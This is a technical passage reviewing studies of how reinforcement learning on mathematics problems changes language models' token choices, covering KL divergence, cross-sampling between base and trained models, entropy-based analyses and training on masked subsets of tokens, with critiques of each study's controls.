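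Its average depends on who wrote the text, however. If the trained model draws the token from its full distribution, the expected difference at that position is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{RL}}}\left[\Delta \log p\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) \ge 0$$

If the base model draws the token, the expected difference in log-probability (trained minus base) is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}})$, which is never positive. Training therefore appears to have raised token probabilities when the two models are compared on the trained model's text, and to have lowered them when the same models are compared on the base model's text.

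### Position in the answer and growth during training

In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence is highest at the beginning of an answer, falls through the middle and rises slightly toward the end. The researchers attribute the early peak to high-level decisions about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to changes in how the model formats its answer and stops. The base model's adaptation to the trained model's style would also produce an early peak, because at the start its context contains no text in that style. Individual answers vary a lot around the average, with high divergence occurring sporadically from beginning to end.

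To follow the change over time, the researchers took checkpoints from the DAPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran each one on answers generated by the final model, at step 200. Divergence from the base model grew steadily, and it grew faster at the 95th and 99th percentiles than at lower ones, so training increasingly changed a small set of positions and left most others alone.

They also compared each checkpoint's divergent positions with those of the final model, dividing the number of positions in both sets by the number in either. This overlap rose slowly for most of the run and sharply near the end. Some rise is inevitable, because the last checkpoint is the final model and its overlap must be 100%. But the late rise suggests that many of the final model's divergent positions were not yet divergent for most of training. Positions close to the threshold could also have kept the earlier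 overlap low, because a small change moves them in or out of the set.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Two related models will agree at many positions however they were trained, because any competent language model can finish a word or copy a term from one line of algebra to the next. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of solutions that someone else has written, is a useful control.

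The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, in five passes. This model diverged from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and by larger amounts. Its divergence was also highest at the start but stayed elevated throughout the answer. Where it diverged, it more often favored tokens to which the base model gave very low probabilities.

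Reinforcement learning also changed the weights less than supervised fine-tuning did. The change was measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, divided by the summed magnitudes of the old and new weights. With the same amount of data and number of steps, this ratio was 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after supervised fine-tuning for the 32B model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 0.00136 and 0.00944.

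In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning used only the correct final answers. Supervised fine-tuning used full solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in one version with long reasoning and in another without. On MATH-500, the average KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 nats after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after supervised fine-tuning without long reasoning. On IFEval, a non-mathematical test of instruction following, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

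They also checked how the base model ranked each token of the trained model's answer. The average shift in rank was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after supervised fine-tuning. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers. If it covers only the tokens that moved, most of them moved by one place. If it covers all tokens, the ones that moved must have moved much further. For example, if 5% of tokens moved, they moved by an average of about 20 places.

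For one word problem about imaginary units of weight, 15 tokens shifted in the reinforcement learning model's answer and 390 in the supervised model's. These counts exaggerate the difference because Huan and colleagues did not adjust for answer length. The supervised model's shifted tokens include many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suggests that its answer was much longer.

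Both studies find that reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning, but neither shows that the reward is the reason. In both, the supervised model learned from another model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. A model already gives its own answers a reasonable probability, so learning from them requires smaller changes. Neither study included supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers, which would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of whose solutions the model learned from.

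A small average difference per token can still be a large difference per answer, because KL divergence adds up. *Sparse but Critical* gives a proof that the divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

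Two models can agree on nearly every token and still almost never write the same answer. Suppose the trained model's answers are 500 tokens long and the figure of 0.084 nats is the average divergence per token from the trained model to the base model. The total is then 42 nats, so a typical answer by the trained model would be about $10^{18}$ times as likely under that model as under the base model.

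### Which tokens the trained model prefers

At a divergent position, training may have promoted a token that was already likely under the base model or one that had almost no probability. To find out which, *Sparse but Critical* compares the two models' $k$ most likely tokens at these positions. For SimpleRL, the lists shared more than 80% of their tokens on average when $k$ was at least 2, and often more than 85%. The overlap was slightly lower for DAPO. For both, the overlap was much lower at $k = 1$, so training often changed the most likely token but mostly kept the same candidates.

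The base and trained models had the same most likely token at about 30% of divergent positions. In these cases, training changed only that token's probability, and some of the divergences may be artifacts of truncation like the one described above. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of divergent positions for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

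The ranks that Akgül and colleagues found on the base model's text agree with this. A new first choice must have ranked second or lower before training, so their average ranks of 2.14 to 2.39 mean that it was usually the base model's second choice. The paper's text reports no new choices from outside the base model's top five, but its table has a few, at 0.01% to 0.12% of all positions, or about 1% to 3% of the changed ones.

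Rank alone doesn't show how likely a token was. When the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98, the second can have at most 0.02. The Alibaba researchers also recorded the base model's probability for the trained model's first choice. It was below 0.01 at about 5% of divergent positions under DAPO, and at almost none under SimpleRL. At most 17% of all positions diverge under DAPO, so training promotes such an unlikely token to first choice at most eight or nine times per 1,000 tokens. These cases are rare, but a single one could redirect an answer. The researchers suggest that they may matter for the improvement in reasoning, since the stronger DAPO model has more of them.

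The clipping limit also affected which tokens training promoted. With clip-higher, a larger share of the new first choices had a very low probability in the base model, as expected from a rule that lets rare tokens rise faster. For small $k$, the clip-higher run's top $k$ candidates also overlapped less with the base model's. For larger $k$, the run with the 0.2 limit had the smaller overlap. That run sometimes raised a token from far down the base model's ranking to third place, but its distributions were so concentrated on the first one or two tokens that a third choice had little effect on what the model wrote.

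The divergent positions have no typical vocabulary. The DAPO model often wrote common function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations where divergence was high, and mostly numerals, operators and structural parts of formulas where it was low. "The" is among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions only because it is so common, and the two models agree at most of its occurrences. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the tokens the base model would not have chosen greedily include "But" and "Wait", often where the reasoning changes course. In the word problem that Huan and colleagues examined, they include "Now", "define", "add" and "second".

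Changing a few tokens can change the whole method of solution. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) compares models before and after RLVR on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. It sorts their answers by strategy, for example whether the model checked each step as it went or only at the end. To measure how well a strategy worked, Chen, Li and Zou gave each model the beginning of an answer that followed it and let the model finish. After training, the models used the more successful strategies more often, but the success rate of a given strategy sometimes hardly changed.

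This can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose one strategy succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. A model that uses the better strategy for 20% of its answers has an accuracy of 40%. If training raises that share to 90%, accuracy rises to 75%, even though the model is no better at carrying out either strategy. If the first few words of an answer determine its strategy, the base and trained models might differ at only a handful of tokens. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, the 2026 version of the study, adds an analysis of individual tokens and argues that reinforcement learning mainly changes a sparse set of critical tokens, which in turn changes how often the model uses each strategy. The classification of strategies is a weak point because another language model defined them for two of the three kinds of task.

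### Entropy at the changed positions

Many researchers expect RLVR to act mainly on high-entropy tokens, where the base model spread its probability over several options. Wang and colleagues tested whether the same positions keep high entropy during training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with DAPO for 1,360 steps, then sampled 16 answers from the final model for each question in six sets of mathematics problems. They ran the base model and several checkpoints over these answers and marked the 20% of positions where each model's entropy was highest.

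After training, 86.67% of these high-entropy positions were the same as in the base model. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the two models would share about 173 of their 200 high-entropy positions, compared with 40 by chance. The overlap fell in two steps, although Wang and colleagues describe the decline as gradual. It dropped from 98.70% at step 112 to 93.04% at step 160, then stayed almost constant until step 800. By step 864 it had dropped to 87.45%, and it barely changed after that.

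However, chance is a weak baseline for this overlap. Word endings are more predictable than sentence openings, so two models trained entirely separately would also share many high-entropy positions. Without such a pair for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 86.67% is due to RLVR changing the base model little and how much is due to the structure of text.

Wang and colleagues also divided the tokens into 20 equal groups by their entropy in the base model and measured the average change in entropy in each group. Entropy rose most where it was already high and hardly changed where it was low. However, the model's most likely token can change even when entropy stays the same.

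*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a more direct test. Qwen3-14B generated the first 64 tokens of its answers to 32 mathematics problems by greedy decoding. The base model and a version trained with 200 steps of reinforcement learning then scored these 2,048 tokens. At each position, Verma compared the base model's entropy with the absolute change in the token's log-probability between the two models.

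The rank correlation between entropy and size of change was 0.95, so ranking the tokens by either gave almost the same order. The linear correlation was lower, at 0.626, because the changes grew unevenly with entropy. The upper half of the tokens by entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change, the top 10% for 70.3% and the top 5% for 49.9%. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes almost only "fork tokens", the book's term for any position where the model is uncertain.

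The top 5% is a small sample of about 100 tokens, or three per problem, all from one training run. These tokens also come from the beginnings of answers, where *Sparse but Critical* found the largest changes.

A more serious problem is that the softmax alone would produce a strong correlation. At a temperature of 1, the effect of a token's logit $z_j$ on its log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial z_j} = 1 - p_j$$

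The closer a token's probability is to 1, the less a change in its logit affects its log-probability. If training adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, the log-probability rises by 0.22. For a token with probability 0.999, the same change raises it by only 0.0004, which is more than 500 times less. In greedy decoding, every token is the one the base model rates most probable, and at low-entropy positions its probability is close to 1. So even if training changed that token's logit by the same amount at every position, the measured change would be concentrated at uncertain ones. Verma's result is therefore good evidence that the model's behavior changed mostly where it was uncertain, but weak evidence that training changed the logits more at those positions.

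The same reservation applies to the entropy ratios reported by Akgül and colleagues. They found that the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high where the two models' first choices differed as where they agreed. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their logits differ by only 0.4, so a small change reverses their order. At 0.97 and 0.03 the logits differ by 3.5, and reversing the order takes a much larger change.

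Overturning a confident prediction is therefore a much larger intervention. In *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO's divergent positions cover a wide range of base entropy, including some where the base model was confident, while SimpleRL's are more concentrated at high entropy. The two runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B link this difference to clipping. A larger share of divergent positions had low base entropy with the limit at 0.28 than with it at 0.2. This makes sense because every alternative at a confident position starts with a low probability, and clip-higher lets such probabilities rise faster.

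High entropy doesn't guarantee a change either. Most positions with little divergence had low entropy, but a noticeable share had high entropy, so the model stayed undecided there in much the same way. The base model's entropy predicts well where a conservative recipe changes the model, but it predicts less well for DAPO, which Wang and colleagues also used. A method limited to high-entropy positions would miss the confident predictions that DAPO reversed.

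None of these comparisons shows that the changed tokens made the answers more accurate. Some changes may only reflect a new opening phrase or a different way of presenting the final result. Such changes would appear at the start and end of answers, where the differences peak. To test the effect on accuracy, researchers have to swap the two models' token choices during generation.

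## Changing token choices during generation

Researchers swap token choices by having either the base model or the trained model generate most of an answer while the other supplies the tokens at selected positions. If a few choices explain the trained model's advantage, inserting them into the base model's answers should raise accuracy, and inserting the base model's choices into the trained model's answers should lower it.

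### Cross-sampling

*Sparse but Critical* calls this procedure cross-sampling. At each step, both models compute next-token distributions from the same text so far. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the intervening model samples the next token. Otherwise, the primary model does.

A budget limits the number of interventions, and once it runs out, the primary model finishes the answer alone. To see how accuracy depends on the budget, the researchers had the primary model finish the answer after each intervention. They scored the result, then resumed cross-sampling from the unfinished text.

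They applied this to Qwen2.5-32B and its two trained versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, with 32 answers per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens. In the forward direction, the base model is primary and the trained model intervenes, and in the reverse direction they swap roles. The table shows how many tokens it took to bring the primary model roughly to the other model's accuracy, excluding interventions where both models drew the same token.

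| AIME problems | Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
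| 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.47% | 4.8% | above 33% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

On the 2024 problems, changing 38 tokens per answer closed the gap to SimpleRL. Closing the larger gap to DAPO took seven times as many tokens, but only twice the share of each answer. Dividing the counts by the shares suggests that the mixed answers were about 1,000 tokens long with SimpleRL and 3,600 with DAPO. The general pattern was the same for Mistral-Small-24B.

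On the 2025 problems, the base model with 13 tokens from SimpleRL scored slightly higher than SimpleRL itself. The researchers suggest that combining the two models may avoid some of SimpleRL's failures. But the difference is just over one percentage point on 30 problems, which could easily be chance.

The reverse results are weaker evidence than the forward ones, because far more kinds of disturbance can spoil a correct answer than can repair a wrong one.

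### Gradual curves

As the swap budget grew, accuracy steadily rose in the forward direction and fell in the reverse direction, with no sharp threshold. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The researchers conclude that the benefit of training is spread over many token choices in an answer.

The averages would look the same if each answer had only one decisive token. Suppose each answer contains 40 swaps, exactly one of which makes it correct, and that swap is equally likely to be any of the 40. After ten swaps, a quarter of the answers are correct, and after twenty, half are. The average rises smoothly even though each answer becomes correct at a single swap. Resampling the answer before and after each swap would show whether it has one decisive token or several.

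### How much of the recovery is guaranteed

With a threshold of zero, the trained model supplies the token wherever the two distributions differ, so the mixed model is identical to the trained model. A low enough threshold therefore guarantees full recovery, and the experiment can show how few swaps are enough to achieve it.

*Sparse but Critical* proves a related bound for a version of cross-sampling that uses a threshold on the KL divergence from the primary to the intervening model:

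$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{int}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

Here $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{int}}$ are the distributions over whole answers of the mixed and intervening models, and $N_0$ is the number of tokens the primary model writes. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 950 such tokens, the limit is 28.5 nats, which is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy, so the high accuracy at practical thresholds is an empirical finding. The true divergence is usually much smaller than the limit because most positions are well below the threshold.

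But the number of swaps depends on the threshold, and the researchers used a different one for almost every setting. In the forward direction, the threshold ranged from 0.002 for Mistral to 0.1 for DAPO on the 2025 problems. The figures in the table are therefore rough upper estimates of how many tokens matter, and a better rule for choosing positions might require fewer swaps.

Akgül and colleagues ran a version with greedy decoding, inserting the trained model's first choice wherever it differed from the base model's. This always produces the trained model's own greedy answer, so it was guaranteed to recover that model's accuracy. They report that the accuracies matched exactly in all four pairs of models, but this adds no evidence about cause beyond the small number of differing tokens.

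A variant by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem. They also insert the trained model's first choice wherever it differs from the base model's, but they sample from the base model at all other positions, so the mixture never becomes identical to the trained model. They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. The mixture achieved 90.5% of the trained model's gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

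On MATH-500, the same rule recovered all of the gain for this pair, 89% of the gain for Qwen3-8B, and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. Where the two models have the same first choice, training may still have made the model more confident in it, but this extra confidence seems to contribute little to accuracy.

### What a few tokens can carry

Both procedures run the trained model at every position to decide both where to intervene and what to write. The trained model reads the whole unfinished answer each time, so a single token can carry the result of a lot of computation. If the trained model supplies the correct value at the end of a hard calculation, the base model only has to copy it into the next line.

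*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) paired Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 13 times as many parameters. Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the larger model wrote a single token. With about 13% of tokens from the larger model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the reasoning version of the 0.6B model.

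The small model lacked some of the large model's abilities, yet swapping a minority of tokens was enough to transfer much of the performance. Recovering performance by swapping a small share of tokens therefore does not by itself show that the base model already had the ability. For models of the same size, that conclusion needs other evidence, such as the inserted tokens ranking high in the base model's own distribution.

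### Choosing the positions

*Sparse but Critical* includes a control for DAPO on the 2024 problems that inserts the trained model's tokens at random positions. Accuracy rose much more slowly than with cross-sampling. This control is easy to beat, because the two models nearly agree at most positions, so a random swap usually changes nothing. The paper has no control that selects positions by the base model's entropy alone.

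Shen and colleagues let the 8B model write more tokens in their two controls than in their main method. The small model's average accuracy was 26.4% when the 8B model wrote a random quarter of the tokens and 25.7% when it wrote the first quarter of the answer, compared with 29.1% when it wrote only 4% of the tokens, at positions chosen by disagreement. A random quarter of positions should include about a quarter of the important ones, which would explain why it helped at all. The weak result for the first quarter suggests that a good start is not enough.

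Akgül and colleagues tested whether the base model's entropy could identify which tokens to change, without a comparison with the trained model. They inserted the trained model's first choice wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, equivalent to about 3.3 equally likely choices. This rule selected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's performance exactly for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, came close for the same model with PPO, and improved substantially on the base model in the other two model pairs.

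Shen and colleagues also found that selecting by entropy recovered most of the large model's pass@8 with few interventions. Their main measure of disagreement already contains the base model's entropy, though. It is the cross-entropy between the base distribution $p_b$ and the reasoning model's distribution $p_r$:

$$-\sum_j p_{b,j} \log p_{r,j} = H(p_b) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_b \,\|\, p_r)$$

A position can therefore score highly because the base model is uncertain, even if the two models agree completely. Some of the reported overlap between disagreement and entropy comes from the measure itself.

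Zhang and colleagues measured the connection without this problem. They marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models and tried to identify them using only the base model. When they compared a random marked position with a random unmarked one, the base model's entropy was higher at the marked position about 95% of the time. A classifier using six features of the base model's output found 90% of the marked positions, and 54% to 62% of the positions it selected were marked.

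None of these tests used a model trained with DAPO, whose changes are harder to predict from entropy. Entropy also does not indicate which token to write. In all of these experiments, that token still came from the stronger model.

### Choosing the tokens

To test whether the specific token matters, Akgül and colleagues replaced the trained model's choice with a random one from the base model's 20 most likely tokens. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. But a random token from the top 20 is often a bad choice, so this control mostly shows that bad choices lower accuracy.

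Zhang and colleagues used a stricter control. Their mixed answers all began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. They first measured the effect of this word alone. Then they also used the base model's own top choice at every position where the two models disagreed, which removes the randomness at those positions without using the trained model's choices.

| Change to the base model's answers | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
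|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Begin with "Alright" and use the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 91% |

The trained model's choices raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points more than the base model's first choices did at positions selected by the same rule. This difference is about 40% of the total gain and is the best evidence in these studies that the particular tokens matter. The smaller differences are less certain. The base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated runs, and adding one more word to the opening halved the opening's apparent benefit.

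*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. This is a stronger effect than the 17% to 35% in the table, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the exact opening, the model and the difficulty of the problems. A suitable opening may lead the base model into a style of text in which careful reasoning is common.

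Imitating the trained model's style later in the answer did not help. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" whenever it was about to place a section heading directly after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. In another test, they inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Inserting the word at a fixed kind of position can interrupt reasoning that was going well, whereas the trained model uses the context to decide when to write it.

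### Interchangeable words

Most of the inserted tokens look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These answers contained 9,099 visible changes, about 240 each. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and 12% were changes to mathematical formatting. Less than 3% involved words such as "Wait" and "Alright" or the prefix "Re", as in "Re-check".

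In the reverse direction, too, the base model's replacements were mostly plausible and often meant the same as the words they replaced. *Sparse but Critical* infers that the models are sensitive to differences a human reader would consider trivial. This is possible, since every new word changes the context for all later predictions. But the experiments changed trivial and important words together, so a few important ones could account for the whole effect. Inserting only the interchangeable words would settle this, but neither study did so.

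Whichever words are responsible, they affect much of the text that follows them. Zhang and colleagues' mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The base model wrote 96% of these tokens, but in contexts it would seldom have reached on its own.

The mixture also kept some of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its advantage was statistically significant over the trained model but fell just short of significance over the base model. As a control, the researchers chose one of the two models at random to write each whole answer, with the trained model writing 92% of them. This matched the token-level mixture's average accuracy but solved only 61.5% of the problems, so switching models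 between answers did not produce the same gain as combining them within an answer.

### Steering the base model's activations

Researchers can also change the model's internal activations during generation instead of replacing tokens. They add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the activations toward a certain behavior, and the model then generates its own tokens.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steers base models toward the behavior of reasoning models and measures how much of the accuracy gap between them this closes. It covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning in four pairs, on another model's solutions in four, and with both methods in one. In two comparisons of equal-sized models, at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, steering closed substantially more of the gap for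 the model trained with reinforcement learning. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, steering closed only about 20% of the gap. These results fit the finding that reinforcement learning changes fewer token choices than supervised fine-tuning does.

Steering does not always work. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) looked for a direction in the activations that makes a model backtrack, that is, abandon a line of reasoning and try another. A vector computed from the base model's activations reliably caused backtracking in the reasoning model, but neither this vector nor one computed from the reasoning model caused backtracking in the base model. The base model thus had a representation related to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. At least for this behavior, steering the base model was no substitute for training, which had to build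 or strengthen a connection between the representation and the output.

A third approach, *RAST* (2025), guides a larger base model by transferring the effect of reinforcement learning from a small model. In one example from MATH-500, the larger model checked its own work with this guidance, but followed a single line of reasoning with many errors without it. The approach relies on the large base model already agreeing with its trained version at most tokens. A 32B base model agreed on 95.22% of the tokens in its trained version's answers.

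### Different temperatures for high-entropy tokens

Wang and colleagues changed the randomness of the choices without a second model. They used Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, and gave each position one of two temperatures according to its entropy:

$$T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\text{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672 \\ T_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold separates the top 20% of tokens by entropy from the rest. The experiment kept one temperature at 1, varied the other, and measured average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

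Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at high-entropy tokens improved accuracy, but raising it elsewhere hurt performance and could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens benefit from more randomness than other tokens.

But much of this asymmetry follows from the softmax. At a high-entropy position with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, doubling the temperature changes them to 0.55 and 0.45. At a low-entropy position with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, it raises the unlikely token's probability from 0.001 to 0.031. If a 10,000-token answer has 8,000 such low-entropy positions, the expected number of unlikely tokens rises from 8 to about 245. Lowering the temperature at these positions has almost no effect, because the model already chooses the likeliest token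 nearly every time. The harm from extra randomness therefore shows that mistakes at low-entropy positions make answers worse, so it isn't evidence that those tokens are unimportant.

The drop in accuracy after lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens is more informative. It suggests that this model's reasoning depends on some variety at uncertain positions, and that always choosing the most likely token there is worse on average. This may not hold for other models. When Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness from Qwen3-4B-Base's token choices at the positions of disagreement, its accuracy rose slightly.

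## Training on only some of the tokens

Unlike cross-sampling, which changes what a finished model writes, selective training changes which tokens a model learns from. The model writes complete answers as usual, but the training algorithm calculates the update from only some of the tokens. If the model improves as much as one trained on every token, the selected tokens were enough to produce the improvement.

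### The 20% mask

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to high-entropy tokens. In each batch, they rank the tokens of all the answers together by entropy and find the cutoff $\tau$ for the top 20%. They then multiply each token's term in the DAPO objective by an indicator, which is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it:

$$\mathbb{I}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau] \cdot \min\left(r_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, A_i\right)$$

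The other 80% of tokens add nothing to the gradient, although the model still reads them as context.

They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, in separate runs with the mask and with all tokens. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows how each masked model differed from the one trained on all tokens, with score differences in percentage points.

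| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +7.71 | +11.04 | +4.10 | 24% longer |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.21 | +4.79 | +2.99 | 61% longer |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.25 | +0.83 | +0.53 | 37% longer |

The two AIME sets account for three quarters of the 32B model's total gain. The model gained an average of about 1.5 points on the other four benchmarks.

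The main results give one score per condition and don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. This variation can be large: when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO three times, changing the order of the problems, the standard deviation was 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points on AIME 2024 and 4.5 on AIME 2025. If larger models vary as much, chance could explain the 14B model's AIME gains, but the 32B model's 11-point gain on AIME 2025 would be harder to explain that way.

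Keeping 10% or 50% of the tokens instead of 20% made little difference for the 8B model. For the two larger models, 10% did slightly worse than 20%, and using all the tokens did clearly worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B model on only the bottom 80%, its performance fell substantially, even though it learned from four times as many tokens as it did with the top 20%.

The mask also helped on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Two 32B models trained on only the highest-entropy 10% or 20% of tokens in mathematics answers beat a model trained on all the tokens. The accuracy curves were so noisy that Wang and colleagues smoothed them over windows of ten.

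Evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems at first and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B before starting RLVR. The masked version then scored higher than the unmasked one, but both scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

### Do high-entropy tokens account for the gains?

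Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all of the improvement from RLVR, but many of the masked tokens would have contributed little anyway. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient pushes a sampled token's logit in proportion to $A\,(1-p)$, where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $p$ is the token's probability. The factor $1-p$ is the same softmax factor that makes confident predictions hard to change. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw, it equals the fork probability, which Zhao and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their fitted curves imply that the top 20% of tokens hold about 70% of the total fork probability in a correct answer and 60% in a wrong one. By this measure, dropping the other 80% removes only 30% to 40% of the push.

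The kept tokens also gain influence. Zhao and colleagues trained with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 0.2 has almost no effect. With a mask, the steps therefore stay about the same size, but the kept tokens determine their direction.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing control, a random mask. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on a random 20% of the tokens finished less than one percentage point below full DAPO. In a second set-up with more data and repeated runs, the random mask scored an average of 0.7 points below full DAPO, and a mask that kept only tokens with high next-token entropy scored 0.04 points below it. The spread across runs was 0.5 to 1.1 points, so these averages barely differ. The high-entropy mask scored 2.6 points above full DAPO on the MATH benchmark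 but 4.0 points below it on AIME, where Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains.

It makes sense that a random mask works. If the algorithm keeps each token with a probability of one fifth and multiplies its gradient by five, the overall gradient is noisier but has the same average. So the fact that training on a fifth of the tokens is enough doesn't show that this fifth accounts for the gains. If it did, each of five separate random fifths would account for nearly all of the improvement, which is impossible.

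The result for the bottom 80% is better evidence that high-entropy tokens matter, since the same model did much worse when trained without them. But policy entropy also fell much lower in this run than in the others. Zhao and colleagues saw a more extreme drop when they gave the largest weights to the lowest-entropy tokens, with policy entropy collapsing to 0.01 nats and accuracy ending 6 to 14 points below DAPO. The model may have stopped trying alternatives, in which case the poor results don't show that low-entropy tokens carry no useful information.

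He and colleagues found that a model can learn from low-entropy tokens. They divided the tokens into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether the token's entropy was above the average for the prompt's answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each group separately. Training on low-entropy tokens improved the model early on, but the gains soon leveled off. Training on the low-entropy tokens of correct answers eventually reached the same average accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on the high-entropy ones, but took 5.5 times as many steps, and its pass@32 was 12% lower. For wrong answers, training on the high-entropy tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on the low-entropy ones.

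### Longer answers and higher entropy

Until performance began to level off, policy entropy stayed higher with the 20% mask than with 10%, 50% or all of the tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the mask's benefit to the extra exploration that came with higher entropy. They suggest that the 8B model gained little because it was too small to make use of that exploration.

The masked models also wrote longer answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens because the tokens that end the reasoning and present the final answer usually have low entropy, so the mask removes the updates that reinforce them. With less reinforcement for stopping, the model can reason longer on hard problems but leaves more answers unfinished. When they trained with Wang and colleagues' released code, 10.9% of the AIME 2024 answers reached the 20,480-token limit without a result, compared with 4.6% for DAPO.

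Response length matters for these models. When Wang and colleagues raised the response length limit for the masked 32B model to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose by another 4.6 points. Better reasoning may produce longer answers, so it would be wrong to subtract the effect of length entirely. But part of the gain could come from learning to stop later, which has little to do with choosing better at uncertain points.

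### Repeating the experiment

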